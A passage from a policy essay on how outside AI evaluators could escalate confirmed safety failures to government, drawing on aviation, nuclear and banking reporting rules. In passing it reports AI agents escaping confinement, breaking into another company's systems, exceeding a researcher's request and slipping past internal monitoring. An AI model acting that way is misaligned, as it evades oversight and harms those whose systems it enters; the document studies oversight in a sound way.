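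Ortega's main argument is that this makes it easier to decide whether to report under pressure. He contrasts it with the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead to" death or other grave harm. On-call staff may not know what could plausibly happen to a water treatment plant. But if the company has already written down what its model cannot do, they only have to check whether the model has just done it.

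Nuclear regulation works in a similar way. Ortega gives the example of a utility that notified the NRC in 2024 because a plant's secondary containment had been out of action for eight hours. Secondary containment helps keep radioactive material in after a meltdown. There was no sign of a meltdown, but losing a barrier that the plant's safety depended on was enough to require a report.

The gap in the monitoring is the same sort of event. If the company has claimed that its software would catch an agent trying to escape, the evaluator has shown that the claim is false. She only has to demonstrate that the gap exists, which she can do with a test that the company's engineers can repeat. She doesn't have to predict whether an agent will try to escape, and the need for that prediction is what made aviation's exceptions hard to apply to her case.

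Ortega's proposal would need changes to cover her. He limits it to publicly released models, but her finding, like the Hugging Face incident, concerns agents that the company uses internally. He notes that companies could also write such cases for internal use. He also puts the duty to report on the developer, and her company has already dismissed her warning.

Ortega admits that this trigger gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible. He suggests that the agency review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But broad claims bring back the vagueness he was trying to remove, because someone must again decide what is unacceptable.

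"Weakens" also sets the threshold too low. If a company claims that its monitoring catches 99% of simulated escapes, and it catches 988 out of 1,000 in the next test, the claim is slightly weaker, but no official would want a report about it. Ortega leaves the standard of proof to later work. One possible standard is whether the company could still honestly make the claim. It could after a result of 988, but not if a setting let an agent avoid the monitoring altogether.

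A custodian's rule could take effect before governments demand national security cases. From 2028 Illinois will require large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. These frameworks will contain claims that an evaluator can test. Some claims will be too vague to disprove, but a contract could list specific ones for the evaluator to check.

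### Lost control and stolen weights

Gomez and colleagues designed an eight-part test for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. Three events qualify immediately, even if they have not hurt anyone: a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. They took the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report a single case of smallpox without waiting for it to spread. Arnold and Llerena also think that theft and loss of control should be reportable even if they cause no harm.

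Theft of model weights is a clear trigger because someone either has or hasn't copied them, so there should be few false alarms once a company has confirmed the facts. The company's security staff will usually know first, and an evaluator might never find out. The warning may come months before any harm, but it will come too late to undo the theft.

Loss of control is much vaguer. A laboratory can test a patient for smallpox, but there is no equivalent test for whether a developer has lost control of an agent. The term might cover both an agent that deletes a folder it was supposed to leave alone and one that breaks into another company's systems.

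But even a fairly loose definition might be manageable. If ten developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, the government would receive 800 reports, or about three every working day. A handful of experts could read them all, which nobody could do with the banks' reports. The number would rise as companies ran more agents, but the government could tighten the definition once it understood the common cases. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to make such adjustments.

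A custodian needs a narrower definition, such as one that counts only cases in which an agent leaves the environment its developer confined it to or acts without permission on someone else's computers. Logs would usually show whether this had happened, and nobody would have to decide whether the agent was deceptive. The definition would cover both the Hugging Face break-in and the escape that ended on GitHub. It would apply less clearly to an April 2026 test that KQED describes, in which a researcher dared an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a sealed-off system and get in touch. The model did so and then went further than asked. The escape should not count, because the researcher requested it, but whatever the model did beyond the request probably should.

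### Many small incidents

Some dangers become visible only when someone adds up events that look minor on their own. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a cause and occur within a set period, then judging the group as a whole. European financial firms already have to do this with related computer failures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the chatbot Grok, whose users created sexualised images of people without their consent at a rate of about 6,700 an hour. A single image would rate two or three on a five-point severity scale, while all the images together would rate four or five.

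OpenAI's alleged 80 losses of control would be another candidate. If several of the earlier ones had the same cause as the July escape, a rule that grouped them could have triggered a report before the Hugging Face break-in.

Custodians can see patterns across companies that a single developer may miss. A developer sees mostly its own incidents, but METR has examined four companies, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange warnings. An incident that looks like a fluke to one company may look like a general problem to a custodian that has seen it at three. The custodian can also describe the pattern without describing any one company in detail, so the report reveals less confidential information.

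But a pattern takes time to appear, and some patterns persist indefinitely. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the existence of such a group were enough to trigger a report, the trigger would always be met. Gomez and colleagues propose reporting abnormal changes instead, much as banks tolerate some fraud and investigate when losses rise above that level. They acknowledge that nobody yet has the data to determine what level is normal.

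They tried their test on ten incidents, most of them real and well known. Five qualified for international escalation and two for a lesser alert, while three needed no response. This helps find gaps in the definitions, but it can't show how often the test would raise false alarms, because nearly all the incidents were notable enough to have attracted attention already. Measuring that would require applying the test to a few ordinary months of a company's logs. The scoring also required considerable judgement. Two of the five that qualified, the Grok images and the harm to ChatGPT users' mental health, did not reach the required severity in any single category of harm when the team applied the scale's numerical descriptions.

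### What "imminent" means

All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an "imminent" risk of death or serious injury. Some people would also require an imminent risk before anyone could break a confidence at all, but that confuses how soon a harm will come with how bad and how likely it is.

The gap in the monitoring might let an agent do enormous damage, and an agent becomes more likely to slip through as companies hand more work to agents. The evaluator can't say when, or whether, this will happen, so a rule that required imminent harm would force her to keep quiet. The American Bar Association dropped the imminence requirement from its rule for lawyers in 2002.

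Lawmakers have been less strict with employees than with companies about how imminent a danger must be. Illinois protects a safety employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, regardless of when the harm might occur.

Urgency still matters, but it depends more on how long people have to intervene than on when the harm would occur. Gomez and colleagues ask, among other things, whether the window for intervening is narrow. If thieves have just copied a model's weights, an attack may be a year away, but there may be only hours to stop them from passing the file on, so the theft calls for an immediate telephone call. A written report is enough for a danger that is certain to cause harm in five years if left alone but that engineers could fix at any point before then.

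An imminence rule also assumes that whoever noticed the danger will still be watching when it gets close. An evaluator on a three-week contract almost certainly won't be. After she leaves, only the staff who dismissed her warning as exaggerated will be able to see the danger approaching.

### The warning before Tumbler Ridge

A similar case preceded a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with the person who later carried out the shooting. OpenAI said afterward that it had banned the account in June 2025 and considered telling the police, but decided against it because it saw no imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Gomez and colleagues include the company's alleged failure to alert the authorities among their ten incidents.

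OpenAI was a custodian here, since it held information that a user had typed in private. It may have applied the threshold fairly. The shooting was some eight months away, and if there was no sign in June that an attack was close, the risk was not imminent. But by closing the account, OpenAI gave up its best chance of seeing a plan develop there, which made it harder to get the evidence that the threshold required.

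This does not mean that OpenAI should report every user who writes something violent. Nobody outside the company knows how many other users wrote equally disturbing things and hurt no one. If there were thousands and OpenAI had reported them all, many of the reports would have been about people writing crime novels or venting about their boss, and the police might have paid little attention to the one about the shooter. Even without those other reports, a report might not have prevented the shooting. The psychologist's warning to the police did not save Tatiana Tarasoff.

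A threshold between these extremes would require a report of any serious and specific threat, regardless of when it might be carried out. California's rule for therapists works roughly like this. Such a rule might still not have covered the Tumbler Ridge case if the user never named a victim.

The state AI laws would not have helped, because their reporting duties cover only harm that a model causes or contributes to, or a model's deception of its developer. Under Gomez and colleagues' test, the case also needed no response, because AI was a possible way to detect the danger and had not caused it.

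An evaluator has a much easier problem than OpenAI had. OpenAI was trying to pick out one future killer among hundreds of millions of users, nearly all of them harmless. An evaluator examines one company's safeguards and can repeat her test until she is sure of the result, so dropping the requirement of imminence would produce few false alarms. A rule for evaluators could require a report when the danger is grave, the failure of a safeguard is confirmed, and the company has not fixed it. Urgency would only determine how many days the company has to fix the failure.

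## How an outside evaluator could take a finding to government

An evaluator can confirm a grave failure that the company declines to fix, and still have no permission to tell the government. Teams from METR and other organisations now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Their public terms cover what an evaluator may publish, but include no agreed route for reporting to an official. Auditors will be in much the same position, because neither Illinois's audit law nor the White House Accord obliges them to report to the government. Charnock and colleagues offer the fullest proposal for such a route. They would let evaluators go to a government body as a last resort, after going to the company's head of safety and its board. They think this may be hard to arrange while companies can choose whether to host evaluators.

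### Who controls the published findings

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators roughly an employee's access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The first was METR's three-week visit to Anthropic in March 2026. METR included the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, and did not ask for their approval. But the report omitted some supporting details without marking the omissions. METR also gave participants a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company withdraw without the public finding out.

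METR says it depends on strong working relationships with the companies and designed the pilot with this in mind. This dependence is a good reason to settle the rules on escalation before an assessment starts, when there are no findings to dispute.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI. They planned to stay two days but stayed six, because OpenAI agreed to two more visits to address gaps in their early drafts. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. An evaluator with so little access may struggle to confirm a failure to the standard an escalation rule would require.

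OpenAI could redact almost anything non-public from the evaluators' report. METR (2026) explains that OpenAI and the evaluators worked out wording to describe the redactions, and that the evaluators stated at the top of the report whether they thought anything important was missing.

Evaluators have since made longer visits. METR lists a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, published on 22 October, in which METR and Redwood found more weaknesses. A week earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access and would publish its results. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic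 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Even without a veto, a company can remove much of what an evaluator reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help other AI developers move faster. METR had kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that they can't check METR's conclusions.

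METR disagreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. The evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, the company reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, which METR read, the company gave a central estimate of just under double and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

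METR had read a private version that expressed less confidence than the public one, and its contract determined how much of the difference it could reveal. Nobody needed to tell the government about the difference between 1.97 and 2, but another evaluator could one day be in the same position with a much more important difference.

### Ten days before a release

Suppose the evaluator who found the gap in the monitoring has only ten days before the company releases a new model. The company will rely on the same software to watch what customers' agents do. She has repeated her test, and it works every time. The company's safety lead has read her notes and thinks no real agent would behave the way her test did. Charnock and colleagues describe four arrangements that an evaluator and a company can agree on beforehand, and her options depend on which one she and the company chose.

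With no formal procedure, the evaluator reports to the staff whose software she tested, and they treat her finding like any other bug. The company takes on no new obligations, so it is more likely to let evaluators in. This also works well when the company agrees with the finding, as Anthropic evidently did with some of METR's. But once the safety lead has said no, she has nobody else to turn to. She could publish, but the model comes out on day ten. If she had to give the company a week's notice, as METR did in its pilot, she would have three days to write the report if she wanted it out before the release. The company might also redact the part that mattered.

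The contract could instead require the evaluator to share her findings with a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be formally accountable for reviewing them and overseeing the company's response. This takes the finding beyond the team that built the software and fits easily with how companies already work. Charnock and colleagues warn that the employee may want to play down an awkward finding, or may lack the authority to do anything costly about it.

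In her case the safety lead may well be the named employee, and she would then have exhausted the procedure on the first day. Formal accountability might still help a little if he had to write down why he rejected her finding, because people tend to be more careful with reasons that a court might read.

If her contract lets her go to the board, she can raise the finding a second time, with people who can order a delay. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could play the same role. Suppose she writes to the board on day three. The directors probably can't judge whether her test was realistic, and they would normally ask the safety lead. A sensible board would have someone independent of both her and the safety lead repeat the test, which might take two days, but the directors might just accept the safety lead's word and go ahead.

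This arrangement depends on a clear threshold for approaching the board, and on a board that is independent enough to listen and strong enough to compel the managers to act. Charnock and colleagues point out that if the evaluator's contract runs out on day five, she may not learn whether the company did anything until her next visit, assuming it invites her back. An evaluator with continuous access, which Anthropic has promised, could check.

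Finally, the contract could allow her to approach a government body if the board sided with the safety lead or didn't answer. She would write that body a report on this one problem, with very little redacted. The contract would set in advance the threshold for reporting, the recipient and what she still had to leave out. Officials may have the power to investigate or to order a repair, and they do not profit from the release. But the company risks legal trouble and bad publicity, and might refuse to host evaluators on these terms.

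She would probably reach the government on about day seven. Three days is very little time for officials who have never seen the software, although a call from them might be enough to make the company reconsider.

A contract that lists these steps without deadlines could therefore be useless to her, because the company could use up the ten days by responding slowly. The contract could instead give the safety lead two days to reply and the board three, leaving five for the government. These deadlines are short, but the company chose the release date and could postpone it if it wanted longer to argue. The contract could suspend the deadlines during the delay. Suspending them makes sense only when the release creates the danger. If agents inside the company are already working under the faulty monitoring, postponing the release doesn't protect anyone from them, so the deadlines should keep running.

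### A last resort without a trigger

Charnock and colleagues recommend escalating concerns in tiers. Significant concerns would go to the named employee, particularly serious or unresolved ones to the board or a similar body, and exceptional ones to a government. However, the package they want companies to adopt now includes escalation only as far as the board. They list escalation to a government among the extensions that companies should pursue alongside the package, and they call these extensions a high priority.

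Evaluators hold back from demanding a right to go to the government because companies host them voluntarily and can turn them away or hire another evaluator who doesn't demand it. This is a strong argument against one evaluator doing so alone, but a weaker one against all of them doing so together. Few organisations can do this work, and several AI companies have publicly promised to host outside evaluators. If every credible evaluator required this right in its contract, such a company could avoid it only by breaking its promise or hiring an evaluator nobody trusted.

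The grounds for going to the government are much less clear. Charnock and colleagues call the criteria for escalation an important question but say they do not examine it. They suggest that a contract could limit reports to cases "such as potential legal violations or imminent threats to safety". The evaluator with ten days might satisfy neither condition, because the gap in the monitoring may not break any law and she can't say when an agent will slip through it.

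The trigger proposed earlier, a grave danger from a confirmed failure that the company has not fixed, would suit her better. But it leaves unclear what counts as "unresolved", a word Charnock and colleagues also use. If the board considers her evidence carefully and honestly prefers the safety lead's opinion, the company would call the matter resolved and she would not. Requiring an independent repeat of the test could settle this. If the failure appears again and the software has not changed, the matter is unresolved, however carefully the directors discussed it. If the failure does not appear, she should have to explain why before going further.

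That would settle whether the software fails, but not how much the failure matters, which is what the safety lead was disputing. If the company has already told the public that the monitoring would catch an agent behaving this way, it can hardly argue ten days before a release that the behaviour is unimportant.

### What the public promises leave out

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. Under the commitment, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would verify that a company follows its safety practices, "report incidents", and help assess whether its models and training are safe. The commitment does not specify whether the reports would go to Anthropic's management, the public or a government, which an evaluator would need to know.

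Amodei offers a precedent from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. But these supervisors work for the regulator, so the government knows about a problem as soon as they notice it. The resident inspectors whom the NRC stations at nuclear plants are also federal employees, as are the inspectors who must be present before an American slaughterhouse can kill an animal for food. An evaluator from METR doesn't work for the government, so unlike these supervisors and inspectors, she needs an escalation rule to reach it.

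Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. He also cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

He is right about the lack of authority. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which suggests that the ties have not silenced it, but it did so under terms that Anthropic had accepted. A right to approach the government would partly answer his criticism. Anthropic could still end METR's access afterwards, but it could not take back what an official had already read.

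The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for this kind of work, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories that September. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to limit the scope of their non-disclosure agreements and to protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. It also says evaluators should have "prompt and unfiltered communication with the companies' boards and other privileged oversight bodies". None of the conditions mentions a government. "Other privileged oversight bodies" could conceivably include a regulator, but the natural reading is a body inside the company, and the company's lawyers would certainly read it that way.

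The Forum would allow companies to redact findings from public reports to protect security and public safety. This is sensible, since nobody should publish instructions for getting past a safeguard that is still in use, but it makes the worst findings the least likely to be made public in full. If the board also ignores them, no one outside the company has the details. A government office could hold those details without publishing them, so it is a natural recipient for findings that evaluators have to keep out of their reports.

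### The terms that decide whether she may speak

Whether the evaluator can go to the government depends mostly on a few clauses that both sides sign before she arrives.

An outside evaluator most needs an exception to her duty of confidentiality, which should name the government office and specify what she may send. It should also cover her employer, because an organisation like METR would normally make the report in its own name. Her employer's internal rules would need a matching exception. METR trains each new employee one-to-one in keeping secrets, with mock interviews in which a colleague tries to get information out of them. Employees trained this way will need equally clear instructions on when to disclose information.

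A company's right to redact matters less for reports to the government than for publication, as long as the contract limits that right to public reports. If the company may also edit what goes to the government, it can remove the finding it refused to fix. Amodei has proposed limits on redaction in public reports. As Charnock and colleagues describe them, a company could remove material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to somebody else, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Those limits are reasonable for public reports, but they would let a company remove too much from a report to the government, because almost any detail of how it monitors its agents is sensitive for security reasons.

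Redaction has worked better in the past. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed a report that Anthropic had written about its own models. Anthropic gave METR the full text and the redacted version, and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR thought they were small and struck a reasonable balance. A contract could use the same method for a report to the government. The company would propose cuts, and the evaluator would tell the official whether any of them affected her own conclusions. METR also asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the documents behind it. Every evaluator should ask this, since an employee may have found the same problem months earlier.

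Contracts also cover compelled disclosure, in which a court or an investigator with legal powers demands the information. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluator notify the company where the law allows it, and seek a protective order or confidential treatment for sensitive material. An evaluator who answers a lawful demand under such a clause has kept her promise, because the company agreed to this exception when it signed.

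This may be the most practical route to a government at present. Officials have to know that there is something to ask for, and METR could alert them by using its right to comment on redactions. If an evaluator writes in public that her conclusions depend heavily on evidence the company removed, a legislative committee or an attorney general can demand that evidence. She has revealed nothing confidential, and the official decides whether to pursue it. But the company could spend weeks contesting the demand, which is too slow if a release is ten days away. This route also depends on an official reading the statement at the top of a technical report and realising what it means.

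METR has government contacts it could take a finding to. It belongs to a cybersecurity task force in California, works with the AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. According to METR's list of updates, its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate in September about the Hugging Face incident. These contacts make it easier for METR to warn an official, but they do not entitle it to pass on what a company told it in confidence.

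A safe harbour is the company's promise not to sue the evaluator for work done in good faith and within the agreed scope. The American cybersecurity agency CISA recommends similar promises for researchers who look for security flaws. Charnock and colleagues would extend the protection to evaluators who report their findings "through the agreed process". If that process ends at the board, the promise would not cover a letter to the government. A contract with a generous safe harbour but no step for reporting to government could therefore discourage the evaluator from going to the government, because she would lose her protection.

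The contract could also preserve any whistleblowing rights she has by law. Charnock and colleagues want individual evaluators to be able to take serious concerns to the authorities without retaliation from the company or from their own organisation. Protection from their own organisation matters because METR might have more to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic than any one of its employees would. But a clause that preserves her legal rights gives her no new ones, and California's protections do not cover outside evaluators. The contract itself therefore has to grant the right, and she would still depend on a court to enforce it.

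The evaluator will also need evidence. Companies may give evaluators company laptops, restrict copies that leave the building and set rules for deleting notes. These are reasonable precautions against spies and competitors, but after a dispute the company may hold all of her records, leaving her with only her memory. Charnock and colleagues mention escrow, in which a third party keeps the notes, as one way to handle sensitive material. An escrow agent could hold a sealed copy of her tests and release it to the named government office once the contract's conditions were met. An official could then check her warning, and the company's secrets would stay protected unless those conditions were met.

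### What auditors will owe the government

From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly audit of whether each large developer is complying with SB 315. Officials will read the findings only after the developer has redacted them, and the auditor has no duty to send officials anything. SB 315 has no equivalent to the part of Section 10A that requires a financial auditor to notify the regulator if the client does not.

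The Illinois law could have required auditors to report to the government with fairly little downside. Charnock and colleagues worry that companies will refuse evaluators who may go to the government, but a large developer covered by the law cannot refuse an audit. The developer can still look for a lenient auditor, which is a good reason for the law to impose the duty on every auditor instead of leaving each one to negotiate it.

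The commitment in the White House Accord is even weaker. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, so a company keeps its pledge by finding one. The auditor or evaluator has made no promise to the government, and would have to report a danger only if its contract or a law required it.

The Accord's auditors may not be a separate group from the evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, and presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this claim plausible. He praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. If a company can satisfy the White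 House by hiring evaluators on terms it negotiates itself, those terms matter more than the Accord.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which government would receive audit reports more routinely. The board, the executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report of each audit, while outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version. Where a regulator receives every report, the auditor never has to decide whether to break a confidence, sending a report is not an accusation, and the company knows from the start who will read it. The drawback is that the regulator also receives commercial secrets unrelated to any danger, whereas under Charnock and colleagues' proposal it would learn about one serious problem and little else.

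Brundage and colleagues also grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. At AAL-1, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. They recommend AAL-2, which involves deeper access and a review of the whole company, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

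These grades affect how officials should treat a warning. An evaluator doesn't need a high level of assurance to prove that a safeguard fails, because she can show the failure to anyone who doubts it. She needs much more to establish that the company has fixed the failure everywhere and is hiding nothing similar. Officials could therefore act on a warning from an ordinary assessment, but they should be slower to close the case when an evaluator with the same limited access reports that no problems remain. Brundage and colleagues also propose that an audit's conclusions lapse once the assumptions behind them stop being true. If a company changed its monitoring after the evaluator's visit, it could no longer rely on her approval, but it could fairly ask her to repeat the test before she complained to anyone.

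Illinois could adopt part of this by requiring the auditor to send the full report to the state on the day the company receives it. That would stop the company from editing bad news. It would do little for the evaluator with ten days, since the next annual audit might be eleven months away. The state would also need a rule for findings that cannot wait for the report.

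## What a duty to tell does to the flow of information

A duty to report is useful only if custodians still learn things worth reporting. A company that expects an evaluator to take her worst findings to the government may show her less, and the government could then learn less than if she had been free to keep quiet. In Denmark and the Netherlands, aviation reports fell by half when the people filing them felt exposed. Nobody has measured the effect on AI companies. But a duty limited to grave dangers could still be useful if companies became moderately less candid, because custodians would pass on many more of the dangers they still heard about.

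### INPO's case for secrecy

In its 1991 review, GAO considered what would happen if the public could read the reports of INPO, the nuclear industry's private inspector. INPO's officials gave four arguments against public access.

INPO measures plants against standards of excellence, so its reports list shortcomings even at plants that meet every legal requirement. The officials' first objection was that publishing these lists would be counterproductive, presumably because readers would mistake a good plant for a dangerous one.

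Second, they argued that people at the plants would be less open, and that INPO would get less detail from the company whose report became public and from other companies too.

They also expected a company that had to answer to the public to become defensive about its finances and reputation. It might focus on meeting the rules instead of exceeding them, and standards across the industry would suffer. Finally, they said publication would make INPO a kind of regulator, when its job was to encourage and help.

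The argument about openness matters most for an escalation rule, but GAO's account of it includes no figures. The argument about defensiveness is weaker than it looks, because the managers at Peach Bottom were defensive even about reports that INPO kept secret.

All four are mainly arguments against publication. An escalation rule sends a finding to an official, who does not have to publish it. INPO already let NRC staff read its reports on condition that they kept them private. But officials cannot always keep such a promise. NRC staff told GAO that they would release any INPO reports they held if the Freedom of Information Act required it. In March 1990 a federal court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO's reports on events at plants, finding that the agency would work less well if it could not keep its promise. An appeal was pending when GAO wrote.

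### The case against staying silent

Retire Nine Mile One, a citizens' coalition that wanted a nuclear plant in New York State closed, made the opposing case in the 1990 letter that D'Amato forwarded to the NRC. The coalition accepted that organisations may evaluate themselves in confidence. But it thought that INPO was inspecting plants in place of the NRC, and that the public should therefore be able to read INPO's reports as it could the NRC's.

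GAO later found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO as a substitute. The coalition also asked how people living near a plant could know that the NRC was fully informed if they didn't know what INPO had found, and that question is harder to dismiss. According to the letter, the owner of the Seabrook plant admitted that it would not fix faults in crucial safety systems until after the plant was running at full power.

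The coalition also quoted an INPO memorandum in defence of secrecy, which warned that the public or politicians might press the NRC to follow up INPO's evaluations "for the purpose of regulatory action". This is an awkward worry for a safety organisation. Plant staff may well talk more freely if they know no regulator will act on what they say, but some of the problems they describe will need a regulator to act.

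Others object that no promise can oblige a custodian to stay silent about a coming disaster. The people the disaster would kill never agreed to the confidentiality, so the custodian and the company had no right to bargain away their safety. California's Supreme Court reasoned similarly about therapists in *Tarasoff*. Charnock and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI evaluators when they propose going to the government as a last resort.

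A defender of secrecy can reply that breaking the promise endangers other people. If the custodian reports one company, the next may hide a danger that the custodian could have persuaded it to fix. The victims of that danger matter just as much, even though nobody can name them. This is a good reason not to report every doubt, but it only weakly supports staying silent about a grave and confirmed danger, when the harm from silence is likely and the loss of future candour is a guess. Still, whoever writes a rule for many cases has to weigh both harms, which requires some idea of how much less companies would tell the custodian.

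### Denmark before and after its 2001 law

Denmark has tried both exposing aviation safety reports and protecting them. Pilots used to send reports to the aviation authority with no guarantee that it would keep them from the press or prosecutors. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the authority to reveal the contents of some reports. According to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, airlines then complained, and the accident investigators stopped giving the authority supplementary information. The authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

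Two years later the head of the air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television why controllers didn't report their mistakes. Parliament took up the matter and unanimously changed the law in 2001. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must now report safety problems and can be fined if they don't. In return, someone who reports within 72 hours is immune from punishment, unless the case involves an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The public has no right to see the reports, and an official who reveals a reporter's name commits an offence. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), no other Danish law guarantees immunity for an offence.

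Danish air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the new system and 980 in its first year, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists. Most of the new reports concerned lesser problems, so this increase, which is famous in aviation, exaggerates what the law achieved. Reports of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow rose from 15 to between 40 and 50.

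A threefold increase in serious reports is still large. If aircraft came too close about equally often in both years, controllers had previously left most of these events unreported. Pilots already reported more freely, and their reports rose less. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives an increase of just over 75% in reports about flights.

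The reports also seem to have made flying safer. They showed that private pilots were straying onto runways mainly at one airport, which had a complicated layout and many training flights. The authority began a campaign in autumn 2002. By Christensen's figures, these incidents rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to nine by 2006. The fall probably wasn't just because pilots stopped reporting, since the authority was still receiving about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year.

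Denmark introduced the duty, the immunity and the secrecy together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The fall in 1998 is better evidence about the effect of secrecy alone, though it is a single comparison in a small country.

A Dutch case suggests that the threat of prosecution can discourage reporting as much as publicity can. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility had to brake when they saw a Boeing 747 under tow on the runway ahead. Prosecutors brought a case against three controllers. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The journalist Julian Moxon reports that Dutch controllers then filed 50% fewer reports. A promise of no penalties may therefore achieve little if a source still faces an investigation and a trial.

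### When pilots and mechanics walked out

Several confidential reporting programmes that US airlines run with the FAA have broken down because employees thought their airline was punishing people for what they admitted.

AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009) reports that Delta's pilots stopped taking part in their error-reporting programme in 2006, and that the pilots' programmes at American, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008. The airline, the union and the FAA had to agree to renew each programme every two years, but they could not agree on when an airline might penalise a pilot who had reported a mistake. According to NBC DFW, the union at American objected to any process that labelled its pilots "reckless". Delta's programme took more than two years to return.

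Comair's mechanics left their programme in 2010. Their union, which represented 530 of them, accused the airline of disciplining members who had filed reports, according to FlightGlobal. The union's president said his members no longer trusted anyone to manage the programme properly (AIN, *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program*, 2010). A year later, Air Wisconsin's pilots withdrew from theirs after a first officer resigned. His crew had accidentally flown into restricted airspace over Washington, and AIN's *Air Wisconsin Pilots Opt Out of Asap* (2011) reports that the union considered his resignation forced.

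These accounts come largely from unions during labour disputes, when withdrawing from a safety programme is a useful bargaining tool. About 170 programmes were running at the end of 2008, so most survived. But the withdrawals show that a source of information can leave all at once over the treatment of one person. Such a loss would matter more in AI, where METR's pilot had only four companies.

Even when a regulator keeps its promise of confidentiality, a court can also order the reports disclosed. In August 2006 a Comair crew tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. During the lawsuits, a federal court ordered the airline to hand over its confidential safety reports. Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) explains that Congress had never passed a law to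 protect them.

The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigned for such a law, estimated that about 98% of the information from voluntary programmes would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. The foundation's magazine, AeroSafety World, does not explain the figure. The estimate looks too high compared with the Danish and Dutch cases, where about half the reports continued.

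People report much more readily when the report doesn't embarrass them. Few people blame pilots for hitting wildlife, and Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA learns of 91% of such collisions involving commercial aircraft.

### The evidence from AI companies

There is no comparable before-and-after figure for AI. The closest evidence is about employees, whose frankness matters because an evaluator gets much of her information by talking to them.

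Most people at the leading developers don't know whether their company has a whistleblowing policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. In interviews quoted by *Call on AI Companies*, one insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using the official channels more than dismissal. The nonprofit AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in AI, has documented six cases in which insiders gave their names and 16 in which they stayed anonymous.

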